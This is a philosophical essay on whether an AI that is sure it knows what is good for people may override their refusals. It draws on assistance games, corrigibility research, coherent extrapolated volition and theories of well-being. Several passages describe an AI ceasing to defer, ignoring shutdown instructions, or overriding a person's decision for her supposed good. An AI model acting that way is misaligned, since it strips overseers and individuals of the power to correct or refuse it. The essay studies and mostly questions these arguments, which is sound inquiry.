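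Critics of Russell's approach call this the problem of fully updated deference. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as a response to Russell's group by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organization. An AI that is unsure of human values has a reason to watch people and learn. Once it has learned all it can, it no longer has a reason to let them correct it, and if it can foresee reaching that point, it may start resisting correction earlier. MIRI fears that the AI will by then have settled on the wrong values.

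A defender of Russell can reply that deference ought to fade once the AI has settled on the right values, since an assistant that knows what is good for people does not need them to tell it. That is a reasonable reply to MIRI, but it means a refusal no longer counts once the AI has that knowledge. Ruth's AI is assumed to have the right values, so her refusal would have protected her only while the AI was still ignorant of what is good for her. The AI might leave her alone anyway because it has learned that she would hate the extra centuries, but then its own estimate protects her, and it would have acted the same way if she had said nothing.

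Designers could try to keep the AI deferential by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this strengthens the robot's incentive to wait but makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of options available to it. Designers could instead make the AI believe that people never refuse anything good for them. Neth doubts this would work, because an AI needs an accurate picture of human psychology for many other tasks, and that picture includes people who lie and deceive themselves.

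### If the AI's model of people is wrong

All these calculations assume that the AI is right about how often people err. If it believes that people refuse 60 percent of good offers but the true figure is 20 percent, it will override 280 refusers in the example above and leave them worse off by an average of 7.9 points each.

Nobody can directly observe that a refusal was wrong, so an AI that is already confident that enhancement is good will tend to count each refusal as an error, conclude that people err often, and give the next refusal less weight. Its confidence and its low opinion of people's judgment would then reinforce each other, and no number of refusals would correct either.

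*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens when the robot's model is right and when it is wrong. A human gives a series of orders, and the robot uses them to infer what she wants, then acts on that inference. The paper proves that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If she isn't, the robot does better by sometimes disobeying, and as it learns, its obedience declines until it follows only the orders that really are best for her. The more irrational she is, the more it eventually gains by disobeying, though it learns more slowly because her orders are poorer evidence.

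Those results assume that the robot's model is correct. The researchers also simulated robots that tracked irrelevant features or missed some that mattered to the human. Robots with extra features obeyed more than they should have but still did better than a robot that obeyed every order. Robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have and sometimes did worse than if they had obeyed every order.

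An AI would misjudge Ruth's refusal if its model of human preferences left out the reason for it. Suppose the model covers health, pleasure, friendship and years of life, and assumes people want more of each, but includes nothing about the proper shape of a life. Then no preferences the model allows could make her refusal correct. Milli and colleagues show that a robot that acts on inferred preferences never obeys an order that would be wrong under every set of preferences it considers possible. Such an AI could only treat Ruth's refusal as a mistake, without weighing it as evidence about what is good for her.

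The researchers propose that the robot obey every order for a trial period while it checks whether its model can account for the orders. If the model often cannot, the robot keeps obeying. In their simulations, a trial of ten orders improved the performance of robots whose models were missing features and did not reduce the long-run performance of the others. The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are reliable.

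Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the trial works only if the rest of the robot works correctly. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original name for assistance games. He imagines a robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one because it gives both the same label. It predicts the human's choices perfectly throughout the trial, then performs the bad action every time afterwards. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would ignore every instruction to shut down, and its own checks would find nothing wrong.

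Carey also builds a small game in which the AI has a 10 percent chance of a sign error that makes it see a loss of 50 as a gain of 54. In half of those cases the error matters, and the AI then presses ahead whatever the human tells it. The resulting loss averages 2.5 points per game, while the most anyone can win is 2, so no strategy gives the human a positive expected result. Adding a shutdown instruction changes nothing, because the faulty AI sees no reason to follow it. If the designers hard-code obedience to the instruction, the human can expect 0.9 points, at least until the AI finds a way to avoid situations where she can give it. The earlier theorems do not cover these cases, because they assume that the AI starts from correct beliefs.

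*Human Control* (2023), which Carey wrote with Tom Everitt, gives conditions under which an AI in an assistance game would shut down whenever an attentive human would ask it to. One condition is that the human never asks for shutdown when continuing would be better. Applied to refusals, this means that people never refuse anything good for them, which is what the AI doubts about Ruth. In 2017, Carey preferred a small, separately verified module that obeys shutdown commands even if the rest of the system is faulty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly makes deference a value in its own right, so it doesn't depend on the AI's uncertainty.

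These results strongly support caution with any AI that people could build and test in the near future. They give less support for deferring to Ruth, because the AI in her case is assumed to judge accurately what is good for people, and such an AI would still stop deferring to her.

### Refusing as deciding

Another reply applies even if the AI makes no mistakes. Russell's AI treats people's behavior as evidence of their preferences over complete future lives, and then tries to satisfy those preferences. In *Humanity Compatible* (2023), the philosopher Ava Thomas Wright objects, following Kant, that people can also act for moral reasons and choose their own ends, and that an AI that considers only preferences misses this.

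Wright imagines someone who declines a treatment he needs because he is afraid of the pain. Wright thinks an AI built along Russell's lines may infer that the patient really wants the treatment, and then force or manipulate him into it. If the patient also strongly prefers not to be manipulated, the AI will at best treat him like a child who won't take her medicine, soothing his fear so that he stops protesting. A Kantian AI would agree that he needs the treatment, but would not claim that he has really chosen it. It would respect his decision first and help him with his fear second.

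Milli's model already allows for people who know what they want and still choose badly, so Wright overstates the case in saying that the economic model can interpret the refusal only as a mistake that better information would correct. But the model treats those bad choices as noise for the robot to filter out, so Wright's main objection still holds. Russell's defenders could also add a preference against being overridden. In the 60 percent case, a penalty of 2.2 points for each override would be enough to make the AI defer. A larger expected benefit would outweigh that penalty, though, so the safety of Mei's refusal would still depend on how much the AI thought she stood to gain.

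Like Kantian critics, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects the assumption that preferences are the basis of human choice and value.

A ballot is some evidence about which candidate would govern better, but officials count it because it is a vote, and they would count it even if they thought the voter was wrong. The election would still be necessary even if a pollster could predict every ballot. If refusing enhancement is like voting, the AI's growing knowledge does not make Ruth's refusal redundant, because the purpose of the refusal was never to inform the AI. Even an AI that can predict her answer perfectly still has to ask, because she has not decided anything until she answers. It takes a further argument to show that the AI must honor her decision however much good overriding it would do.

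## What the refuser would want if better informed

Daniel's refusal rests on a mistake, so an AI might claim to respect him by acting on what he would say if he knew the truth, rather than on what he says. Russell's AI learns from the choices people make. Under Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI instead predicts what people would want if they had learned and thought far more than they have.

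### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred wrongly guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. If a friend who knew better handed it over, Fred would find it empty and wish he had chosen box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A and his volition is for box B. The friend could serve the volition by telling Fred where the diamond is, by giving him box B without explanation, or by secretly moving the diamond into box A. Yudkowsky doesn't rank these options, but the differences between them matter a great deal to someone who has refused an enhancement. Telling Daniel the truth would leave the decision with him, while the equivalent of giving him box B would be enhancing him despite his refusal.

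Fred lacks only one fact, but Yudkowsky's AI would do more than add knowledge. It would also ask what people would wish if they thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. Thinking faster includes thinking smarter, as if a person had more neurons. Becoming the person one wishes to be can remove a desire. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. An AI that could read Fred's mind would see that he simply hates Steve, believes hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by his plan if he hated less. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. Growing up together means that the AI predicts how people would influence one another, since nobody develops values alone. The AI then acts only where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree, which makes the volition coherent.

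Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust such a prediction. Spread is how uncertain it is, as when the AI can predict only a 30 percent chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a man would not want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as he is now. At a short distance, he would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would need a long education first, and at a long distance, he would find the wish incomprehensible.

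Daniel's case begins at a short distance, because correcting one factual mistake might change his mind. If he hears the correction and rejects it, Yudkowsky would probably call his volition muddled, as he does with a Fred who won't consider that box A might be empty but would still be indignant if it were. Ruth has made no factual mistake, so any wiser Ruth who would accept rejuvenation would be at a medium distance or beyond. Mei's case is the most extreme, because the reasons a vastly more intelligent Mei would give for being enhanced might mean nothing to the Mei who refused.

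### Friends and genies

Yudkowsky thinks people should usually respect each other's refusals. Someone helping a friend should not extrapolate the friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. If the friend says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his answer.

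Yudkowsky does not extend this rule to a superintelligence. He imagines giving Fred a genie that warns him his wish is dangerous but grants it when Fred tells it to stop talking back. He sees little moral difference between killing Fred this way and shooting him. He concludes that genies and humans are different, so different precautions apply.

The genie example supports less than it may seem to. Yudkowsky objects to the genie granting Fred's request. A genie that declined would leave Fred as he was, whereas an AI that overrode Mei's refusal would do something to her that she had asked it not to do. Even if a powerful being should sometimes disobey an order to act, it does not follow that it may disobey an order to leave someone alone. Still, Yudkowsky's reasons for restraint between friends are that people predict badly and like to meddle, and the AI in Ruth's case is assumed to do neither.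 If those are the only reasons, her informed disagreement does not settle the matter for the AI.

He does offer one rule that sounds protective. The AI should be conservative about saying "yes" and "listen carefully for 'no'". If people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons nobody can now understand, that is a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. As a prediction becomes more uncertain or remote, its power to justify steering people toward something specific weakens faster than its power to justify a warning.

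The "no" in this rule, though, comes from people's extrapolated selves, not from the people living now. The rule might protect Mei, because it discourages positive acts such as giving her a new mind for reasons she cannot understand. But it could work against Ruth's refusal, because her death would destroy something irreplaceable and an extrapolated Ruth might want to prevent it. Whether rejuvenating her counts as steering or as prevention depends on how someone describes it, so the rule gives weak protection to an 84-year-old who has said no.

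Before he finished the paper, Yudkowsky removed even this rule from the AI's starting design, which is meant to work out what humanity wants. He decided he had confused that design with a description of a pleasant world to live in, where rules about caution and compromise belong. Building such rules into the starting design could make it too hard for humanity to replace that design with a better one. He left the rule in the paper as something humanity might choose later, or that might return to the starting design if it did not get in the way.

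In the same paper, Yudkowsky warns that some results will shock readers. Perhaps humanity will abandon private property, he writes, or everyone will be uploaded, meaning transferred from a brain to a computer, "whether they like it or not". He uses these examples to show why the programmers should hesitate to reject a future that horrifies them, without recommending either outcome. He asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and points out that Americans in 1800 would have been appalled by the America of 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

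His comparison fits the programmers better than it fits Ruth. The people of 1800 would have been objecting to other people's marriages, while Ruth objects only to what the AI would do to her own body. Letting her decide that gives the past no power over anyone else's future. Yudkowsky considers a safeguard, a "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted outcome and can approve or reject it as a whole. This would not help Ruth either, because individuals get no separate veto over their own cases.

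### Why Yudkowsky starts from everyone

In a question-and-answer section, Christian Rovner, a reader with libertarian sympathies, says he is uncomfortable with this last feature because it could let an extrapolated majority coerce individuals. Yudkowsky asks him whether a small minority's belief in some inalienable right should bind people who don't share it. Rovner replies that he wants it to bind only the minority, and that libertarianism is about not imposing one's will on others. Yudkowsky tells him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind.

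He admits that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a starting point that allows coercion. He used to hold such a view, ruling out even the smallest nonconsensual touch, but is no longer sure. His main argument is that a collective that begins with power over everyone can later vote to give each person control of her own life. If the AI instead begins by giving each person that control, nobody can later change the rules for how individuals affect one another, so any error by the programmers would last forever. He also worries about infants, whose own extrapolated wishes might not include growing up into human adults. He guesses that humanity would soon adopt a bill of rights, but refuses to write one because if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

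Infants give little reason to override Ruth or Mei, since a designer could leave infants to the collective and still honor the refusals of competent adults. Yudkowsky would answer that someone then has to define competence, and might define it badly. That is a fair worry, but his argument about one-way choices applies to people as well as to rules. If the collective enhances Mei and then decides that it should have left individuals alone, it may be unable to give her back the mind she wanted to keep, whereas if it waits, it can still offer her enhancement next year. Ruth's case is harder, because for her waiting is irreversible too.

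Later accounts give refusers somewhat more protection. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on an explanatory website Yudkowsky wrote for, presents CEV as too hard to get right for a first advanced AI. Under CEV, the AI should leave a matter alone when people's extrapolated wishes conflict. It should stop something nearly everyone would want stopped, such as an AI turning them into paperclips, but should not interfere with their choice of pizza toppings. The entry also treats giving a vegetarian pepperoni because it would taste best to her as unhelpful. Rejuvenating Ruth because she would enjoy it looks like the same mistake.

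A few people with strong wishes can also outweigh many with weak ones under this version. Arbital's example is a small group that cares intensely about animals and a majority that would gain little by hurting them. This might protect refusers too, since most people would gain little from the enhancement of an unwilling stranger. But if the extrapolation predicted that most of humanity would strongly want nobody to die of old age, Ruth could be outvoted about her own death.

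*Aligned to whom?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still recommends extrapolating all living humans, because that is the obvious arrangement for people who disagree to settle on. The page does not claim that the arrangement is ideal, and it holds that the AI needs to solve only enough human problems to avoid catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the whole subject as a distraction for now, because nobody can yet give an AI any chosen goal and they want governments to stop the race to build superintelligence. The page does not discuss what happens to someone who refuses a benefit.

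### An adviser who is already enhanced

Extrapolating a person's wishes raises a special problem when the question is enhancement. If the AI follows its prediction of what a much smarter, faster-thinking Mei would want, it lets the person she has refused to become decide whether she should be enhanced.

Yudkowsky discusses a related circular problem. A person can't choose a definition of wisdom by asking what she would choose if she were wiser, because "wiser" has no meaning until she has a definition. He suggests starting with her present judgment, improving it by simpler means such as added knowledge, and then asking the improved person how to continue. This gives the process a starting point but doesn't guarantee that the original person would accept where it ends, and Mei has already said she doesn't want to go there.

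Philosophers had worked on a similar problem in theories of what is good for a person. If what is good for Daniel is whatever he would want with full information, then talking to a doctor isn't good for him, because a fully informed Daniel would have nothing to ask. Peter Railton fixed this in 1986 by asking what the informed self would want the actual self to want. In his example, a traveler, Lonnie, feels ill and craves milk, not realizing that he is dehydrated and that milk will be hard to digest. Lonnie-Plus, who knows all this but isn't thirsty himself, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

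Rosati (1995) calls such theories "Ideal Advisor" views. She says they are attractive because they lift us out of our limited perspectives to a point from which we could compare all the lives open to us. Railton's version improves the AI's question to the enhanced Mei. The AI now asks what she wants for the unenhanced Mei, rather than whether she likes being enhanced, which she presumably does. She could answer that a person who values being as she is should be left alone.

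But she could also answer the other way, and an argument by the philosopher David Sobel suggests that she would. In a 1994 article, he argued that an ideal adviser used to a far richer existence might see the ordinary person's life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and might even think her ordinary self better off dead. An enhanced Mei might see Mei's present mind as a terrible injury, although it is a normal human mind that Mei likes. Her advice would then reflect how much she has changed, and the AI would learn little from it about what Mei's life is worth to Mei.

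Sobel also doubted that anyone could compare the lives fairly. He thought that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can make a person unable to judge another without bias. Ruth's adviser would need to know both what it is like to reach the end of a life that feels complete and what it is like to be young for centuries. The adviser might live one life, have her memory erased, live the other and then get both memories back. Sobel replied that remembering a life from a changed point of view is not the same as living it, and that the procedure might drive her mad. Rosati's more fundamental objection is that the traits that allow a person to appreciate one life can prevent her from appreciating another, so perhaps nobody could appreciate them all. Someone altered enough to do so might be so unlike Ruth that Ruth would have no reason to care what she advised.

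David Velleman argued in 1988, against a theory by Richard Brandt, that the same information moves people differently depending on how they represent it. An AI could tell a simulated Ruth that she might see how the next nine centuries turn out, or that she would live nine centuries after the last of her old friends had died. Both might be true. If one description produces a yes and the other a no, there may be no single answer to what Ruth would want if she knew the facts. Advocates of extrapolation recognize part of this problem, and Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* excludes arguments that "hack" a person's brain, even when they would change her mind. But someone has to decide which arguments count as hacks, and a superintelligence that thinks enhancement is good may classify the arguments that lead people to accept it as insights.

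Defenders can reply that an AI needs only a usable estimate of what is good for people, while philosophers were asking for a definition that gives the right answer in every case. The AI could simulate many versions of Ruth, each having learned different things in a different order, and let them bargain and vote. Nick Bostrom proposed a similar parliament for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. This works well where nearly all the versions agree, for example that Ruth should not drink bleach. If they split over rejuvenation, the result depends on which versions the AI includes, and Yudkowsky's own advice about such spread is to keep the options open and wait for a real decision.

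Suppose, though, that every version of Mei says yes. She would be foolish to ignore that, but what to make of it would still be up to her. A woman might learn that nearly everyone who spends a year in a certain convent comes to believe it is the only life worth living, and that she would too. She might take this as a sign that she is missing something or as a reason to stay away, and knowing more about the convent's effects would not settle which. Such choices partly form a person's values, and Mei may be making one when she refuses, by deciding which of her possible selves to listen to. The AI therefore cannot always find a person's values by predicting who that person would become.

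### Refusing to be extrapolated

Ruth might object to the whole procedure and tell the AI to ask her instead of working out what a wiser Ruth would say. Yudkowsky's definition of CEV seems to allow for this, because his poetic summary says that our wishes should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". The AI should count only the desires that a person would want it to count, and it should check this before working out her volition.

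The phrase could refer to Ruth as she is now or to the extrapolated Ruth. If it means Ruth as she is now, the AI must use her actual answer. But that rule would also let people shut out corrections they badly need. A man could order the AI never to consider that box A might be empty, and the AI would have to give him the box even if it is empty. If the phrase means the extrapolated Ruth, the AI must use extrapolation to decide whether she may refuse extrapolation. It might predict that she would drop her objection on reflection, and then proceed as if she had never objected.

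Yudkowsky seems to intend the second reading. He says the attempt should fail harmlessly if the AI predicts that humans wouldn't want a mere machine without an immortal soul to predict them, and that the system should shut down or replace itself if our extrapolated wishes are against using it. In both cases the AI learns of the objection by extrapolating, and the objection has to come from humanity as a whole, so one person's objection has no effect. Asked what happens when someone disagrees with the result, Yudkowsky writes of the "silliness" of arguing with one's own extrapolated volition. But he also says that CEV has no moral authority and that he would be under no obligation to change his opinions to match it.

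That remark suggests a narrower right that Ruth could claim without shutting out the truth. She could let the AI predict her, since an AI that talks to her every day could hardly avoid it, but deny that its prediction counts as her answer. The AI could then tell her what it thinks she would conclude after fifty years of reflection, and why, for her to consider. This goes against Yudkowsky's preference, because he thinks that an AI that argued with people or displayed its reasoning would hurt us, and that people should work out their own philosophies. But if the AI is about to override Ruth's decision because of what it predicts she would conclude, keeping its reasons from her is worse than arguing with her.

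Yudkowsky also considers the possibility that an AI cannot model people accurately without creating conscious simulations of them. If so, predicting what an enhanced Mei would want could mean bringing an enhanced Mei into existence, which comes uncomfortably close to what Mei refused. He would prefer the AI to avoid creating such simulations, and accepts that its predictions about individuals might then be less accurate.

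### From "she would agree" to "she agreed"

Suppose the AI overcomes these difficulties and knows that Ruth would accept rejuvenation if she understood everything relevant. It might then argue that she refuses only because she does not understand, and that rejuvenating her would respect her because respecting a person means acting on her informed choice. The AI would in effect be treating consent she would have given as actual consent.

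The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin attacked this kind of argument in the 1970s. John Rawls had defended principles of justice by arguing that people would have agreed to them if they had not known their own place in society. Dworkin answered that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If a man would have sold his painting for $100 on Monday but learned on Tuesday that it was valuable, no court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

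The AI could point out that the man's hypothetical yes came from ignorance, whereas Ruth's would come from knowledge. But suppose the painting is a fake worth $10, and the owner turns down $100 because he thinks it is genuine. He would gladly sell if he knew the truth. The buyer may tell him that it is a fake and ask again, but still may not take the painting and leave the money.

Dworkin also explained why a hypothetical agreement can seem to carry weight. If someone would have agreed to something because it was in her interest, her interest is the reason to do it, and the agreement adds nothing. So Ruth's predicted yes is at most a sign that rejuvenation would be good for her, which the AI already believed. Restating that good as her consent does not help show that it justifies overriding her.

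This may go too far, because what people would have said sometimes seems to matter in its own right. Suppose two unconscious patients will die without a blood transfusion. One would want it, while the other is a devout Jehovah's Witness who would refuse it, though nobody ever asked him. Many people feel that the surgeon has a reason to withhold the transfusion in the second case that she lacks in the first, even if it would be equally good for both men. Neither has consented or refused, so the difference must lie in what they would have said, or in the convictions behind it.

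Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, argues that hypothetical consent matters in some cases because people value two different things under the name of autonomy. One is sovereignty, roughly having the final say over one's own life. The other is nonalienation, roughly living in a way that fits one's own deepest commitments. Dworkin's objection is strong where sovereignty is at stake, because only an actual decision can exercise it. But an act can fit or violate a person's commitments even if no one asked her about it, so what she would have said can show whether it would alienate her from her own life. The surgeon cannot consult the unconscious Witness, but she can avoid treating him in a way that violates the commitments he has lived by.

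Enoch's distinction gives the AI a stronger justification for enhancement in Daniel's case than in the others. Daniel's deepest commitment is to his wife's memory, and the enhancement would serve it, so enhancing him would not alienate him from what he cares about most. But it would take the final say away from him while he was awake and objecting. That is a serious loss if, as Enoch argues in a later article, consent matters because autonomy is valuable and a life is more autonomous the more control a person has over it.

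Mei and Ruth would lose on both counts. The Mei who would say yes has different commitments from the Mei who refused. If Ruth came to want rejuvenation only after years of instruction had worn away her belief that a life should end, her yes would show that the treatment fits her later convictions. The treatment would still violate her current convictions, which she is awake and able to state.

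## Whether an override would benefit the refuser

An AI that cannot claim Ruth's consent can still claim that rejuvenation would be good for her. Whether that is true depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it, which philosophers call well-being. The AI may know how happy Ruth would be at 300, what she would want by then and how much she would have learned. But it cannot work out from these facts alone which of these things makes her better off, and philosophers still disagree about that.

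The table shows whether an override that goes exactly as planned would make the person better off, according to each of five theories. It doesn't cover whether that would justify the override.

| Theory | A person is better off when | Ruth (rejuvenation) | Daniel (memory) | Mei (intelligence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | her pleasure exceeds her pain by more | Better off if the added centuries are mostly pleasant | Better off | Better off if the new mind is happier |
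| Actual desires | she gets more of what she in fact wants | Worse off by her present desires, better off by those she would acquire | Better off | Worse off by her present desires, probably better off by later ones |
| Informed desires | she gets what she would want if she knew the facts | Worse off if the facts would not change her mind | Better off once he sees his mistake | No clear answer |
| Objective list | she has more of certain goods, such as knowledge and friendship | Better off unless the loss of autonomy outweighs the rest | Slightly better off | Large gain in knowledge, large loss of autonomy |
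| Authentic happiness | she is satisfied with her life, and the satisfaction is informed and her own | Worse off unless she changes her mind by reflection | Better off once he knows the truth | Depends on whether the new Mei's satisfaction is her own |

### Hedonism

Jeremy Bentham, the best-known hedonist, judged pleasures mainly by how long they last and how intense they are. On his view, Ruth's belief that a life has a proper length matters only because an override would distress her. She might grieve for ten years and then start to enjoy her garden again, with nearly nine centuries still ahead of her. Daniel would be happier once he found his memories of his wife clearer than before. Mei would benefit if her new mind were happier, and an AI able to redesign it could probably make it so.

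An AI with that power could defend almost any override in the same way, since it could always add enough pleasure to make up for the distress. Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that gives people whatever experiences they would most enjoy, while they believe that everything in it is real. He thought that plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things and not just feel as if they had. A hedonist AI would have as good a reason to plug Ruth in as to rejuvenate her.

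The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives a hedonist reply. People find more pleasure when they don't aim at it, so they get more of it by caring about writing real novels, and this can explain why the machine repels them. The reply doesn't protect Ruth, because the AI would aim at pleasure on her behalf while she went on caring about whatever she liked.

The same entry describes a choice between eighty years of a fulfilling human life and an oyster's life of faint pleasure that lasts as long as one likes. If Bentham is right, the oyster's life is better if it lasts long enough. Many people would choose the human life however long the oyster lived, and so would agree with Ruth that more time does not always make a life better. That would not mean they agree with her about rejuvenation, since the AI is offering her centuries of human life.

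### Desires before and after the change

According to desire theories, people are better off when they get what they want. Daniel's case is the easy one, because the enhancement would serve his wish to remember his wife, though he may also want to decide for himself what happens to his brain.

Whether an override would benefit Ruth and Mei depends on which desires count. If only present desires count, it would leave both women worse off. But the encyclopedia entry gives a counterexample to that version. A boy whose mother has forbidden him to go to a nightclub holds a gun to his own head. At that moment he wants to pull the trigger to get back at her, though he would clearly be better off putting the gun down.

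Adding up satisfied desires over a whole life avoids this result but creates another problem. Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for another dose every morning. Anyone who doesn't take it suffers. Someone who took it for forty years would satisfy about 14,600 strong desires. If each one counted as a gain, an AI could improve anyone's life by addicting them to the drug and supplying it for life. It could defend Ruth's rejuvenation in the same way, by counting each time she wanted breakfast and got it over nine centuries.

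One could hold instead that creating a desire and then satisfying it leaves a person no better off. On this view, Ruth's new breakfasts count for nothing, and her frustrated wish to die at her own time counts as a loss. But it would also follow that a child who is taught to love music gains nothing from having that love satisfied, and that every new interest brings a risk of frustration with no possible gain. This is hard to believe in the child's case, because her love of music is not a craving she would rather be without.

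A better response gives priority to desires about the shape and content of one's life as a whole. Most people do not want to be addicts, so Parfit's drug is bad for them however many cravings it satisfies. Ruth's refusal expresses a desire of this kind. After a century of renewed youth, however, she may have a different one, and the theory then needs a rule for which desire takes priority. It can't always be the earlier one, because a girl who vowed at ten never to marry, and who is happily married at forty, is no worse off for having broken her vow. Always favoring the later one, though, would mean that any alteration benefits a person if it also changes what she wants from life.

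The girl grew into her new desire, whereas someone else would have produced Ruth's or Mei's. That difference seems to matter, but a theory that looks only at whether desires are satisfied can't account for it, because it concerns where a desire came from. Mei's case also raises the question of how to count satisfied desires. Suppose she now satisfies 8 of her 10 important desires, while an enhanced Mei would satisfy 700 of 1,000. She would satisfy far more desires but a smaller share of them.

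A desire theorist must also decide whether a refusal concerns the refuser's own good. Heathwood, a defender of actual-desire theories, notes that people sometimes sacrifice their own welfare for something else they value, such as dignity or the welfare of others. Ruth might think that living on would be good for her and still believe that a life ought to end. Her refusal would then not be evidence that rejuvenation would make her worse off, and she could accept everything the AI told her about her interests and still refuse.

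### Wants that information would change

Some desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if she knew the facts. The encyclopedia's example is an orphan who has lived in a monastery since early childhood and chooses to stay because he has no idea what life outside as a cook or gardener would be like. He might well be better off leaving. Mei is to some extent in his position, since she cannot know a vastly more intelligent life from the inside. The enhanced Mei could say what the present Mei should want, but the enhancement would already have changed her.

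Ruth may be closer to John Rawls's grass-counter, a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers find it absurd that this could be the best life for the grass-counter, while others accept it if she is informed and not neurotic. If Ruth would still refuse after learning everything relevant, informed-desire theorists have to agree that rejuvenation would be bad for her, unless they accept that the grass-counter has made a mistake.

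Suppose instead that Ruth would change her mind. James Griffin argued that satisfying an informed desire benefits a person only if she actually has that desire when it is satisfied. Teaching a man quantum physics does not benefit him if he has no interest in it, even if he would want to study it were he fully informed. By this standard, rejuvenating Ruth at 84 would not benefit her while she still wanted to refuse. But by 90 she might want to go on living, and each further year would then meet Griffin's condition, so the override could still benefit her later.

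### Knowledge, achievement and autonomy

On objective-list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Richard Arneson came to this view after defending a desire theory, and *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026) explains why. One reason was that people in desperate circumstances learn to want very little. If a slave asks only for a little rest and gets it, a desire theory may imply that he is doing well. Arneson first hoped to correct for this by asking what the slave would want after calm, informed reflection, but he conceded that oppression might damage someone so badly that reflection would no longer help.

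An AI could cite this to argue that mortality has taught Ruth to value her own death. But the slave's wishes shrank to fit options that others had closed, while Ruth is turning down an option that is open. The argument is also too easy to make, because the AI can treat a well-informed Ruth's change of mind as proof and her continued refusal as a sign of permanent damage.

Objective goods differ in whether anyone can impose them. A man who learns against his wishes that he was adopted still knows it. If knowledge is one of these goods, Mei would gain a great deal of it whether or not she wanted it. Achievement is harder to impose, because effort is part of what makes it an achievement. If the AI installed fluent Mandarin in Mei's brain overnight, she would speak it without having achieved anything. A theorem she later proved through hard work with her new mind would be an achievement. So imposed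 enhancement would give her more knowledge at once, but only the chance of achievement.

Some list theorists, called perfectionists, hold that these goods are good for people because they perfect human nature. Their theory supports restoring Ruth's body and sharpening Daniel's memory more clearly than it supports Mei's enhancement. If knowledge is good for Mei because it develops her as a human being, it is unclear whether she would benefit from a change that takes her far beyond anything a human mind can do.

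Autonomy could be on the list too. Arneson thinks it is, and that losing it will sometimes outweigh everything a person gains from interference. But if autonomy is one good among others, it may not support honoring Ruth's refusal. Overriding her would severely violate her autonomy at one time but then give her nine centuries in which to choose and pursue her own goals, whereas death would end her autonomy. An AI trying to give her as much autonomy as possible might therefore override her.

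This reasoning treats her autonomy as a quantity spread evenly over her years. If a decision about how one's life should end counts for far more than a decision about where to live in one's fourth century, an override could leave her with less autonomy overall. Nobody has a scale for weighing such decisions, and an AI's prediction of her future choices would not supply one. On Joseph Raz's account, autonomy consists of adequate mental abilities, a good range of options and independence from other people's control. Enhancing Mei against her will would add to the first two and violate the third.

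### The endorsement constraint

Ronald Dworkin's view implies that the AI could not do this calculation at all. He held that nothing is good for a person unless she approves of it, rather than that her approval adds value to things already good for her. In his example, if a misanthrope's neighbors love him but he thinks their love worthless, it does not make his life better. Will Kymlicka similarly wrote that "no life goes better by being led from the outside."

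This idea, known as the endorsement constraint, would make an override pointless. Rejuvenation could not benefit Ruth while she rejected it, however much pleasure or knowledge it brought. Thomas Hurka pointed out that this follows only if the constraint is strong. If rejecting an enhancement only reduces its benefit, the AI still has some reason to override the refusal.

Arneson, in *Human Flourishing Versus Desire Satisfaction* (1999), argues against the strong version with the story of Samantha, who writes an excellent poem but thinks it worthless because she accepts a silly theory of art. Arneson finds it incredible that her bad theory could cancel the good of having written it. In a second version, Samantha loves someone who loves her back, but she is a Stoic who neither wants nor approves of the relationship. Arneson thinks it is still good for her. He suspects that people accept the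 constraint because they mistake a psychological fact, that people tend to get more out of things they value, for a truth about value.

Samantha is a good counterexample to Kymlicka's claim but a poor model for Mei. She wrote the poem herself and loves the other person, so these goods are in her life because of what she did and felt, and she is mistaken only about their worth. Mei does not have an enhanced mind that she undervalues. A closer parallel would be a Samantha whose hand someone had guided across the page, and far fewer readers would call that poem her achievement.

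The 2026 paper proposes a weaker condition that fits this difference fairly well. An item on the list benefits a person unless she would rationally reject it on reflection. Samantha's silly theory would not survive reflection, so her poem counts as a benefit. Daniel would not reject the memory enhancement if he understood it. Ruth apparently would reject rejuvenation, and Mei might too. The result then depends on what counts as a rational rejection, and an AI that thinks no rational person would turn down nine centuries of health would again conclude that rejuvenation benefits them.

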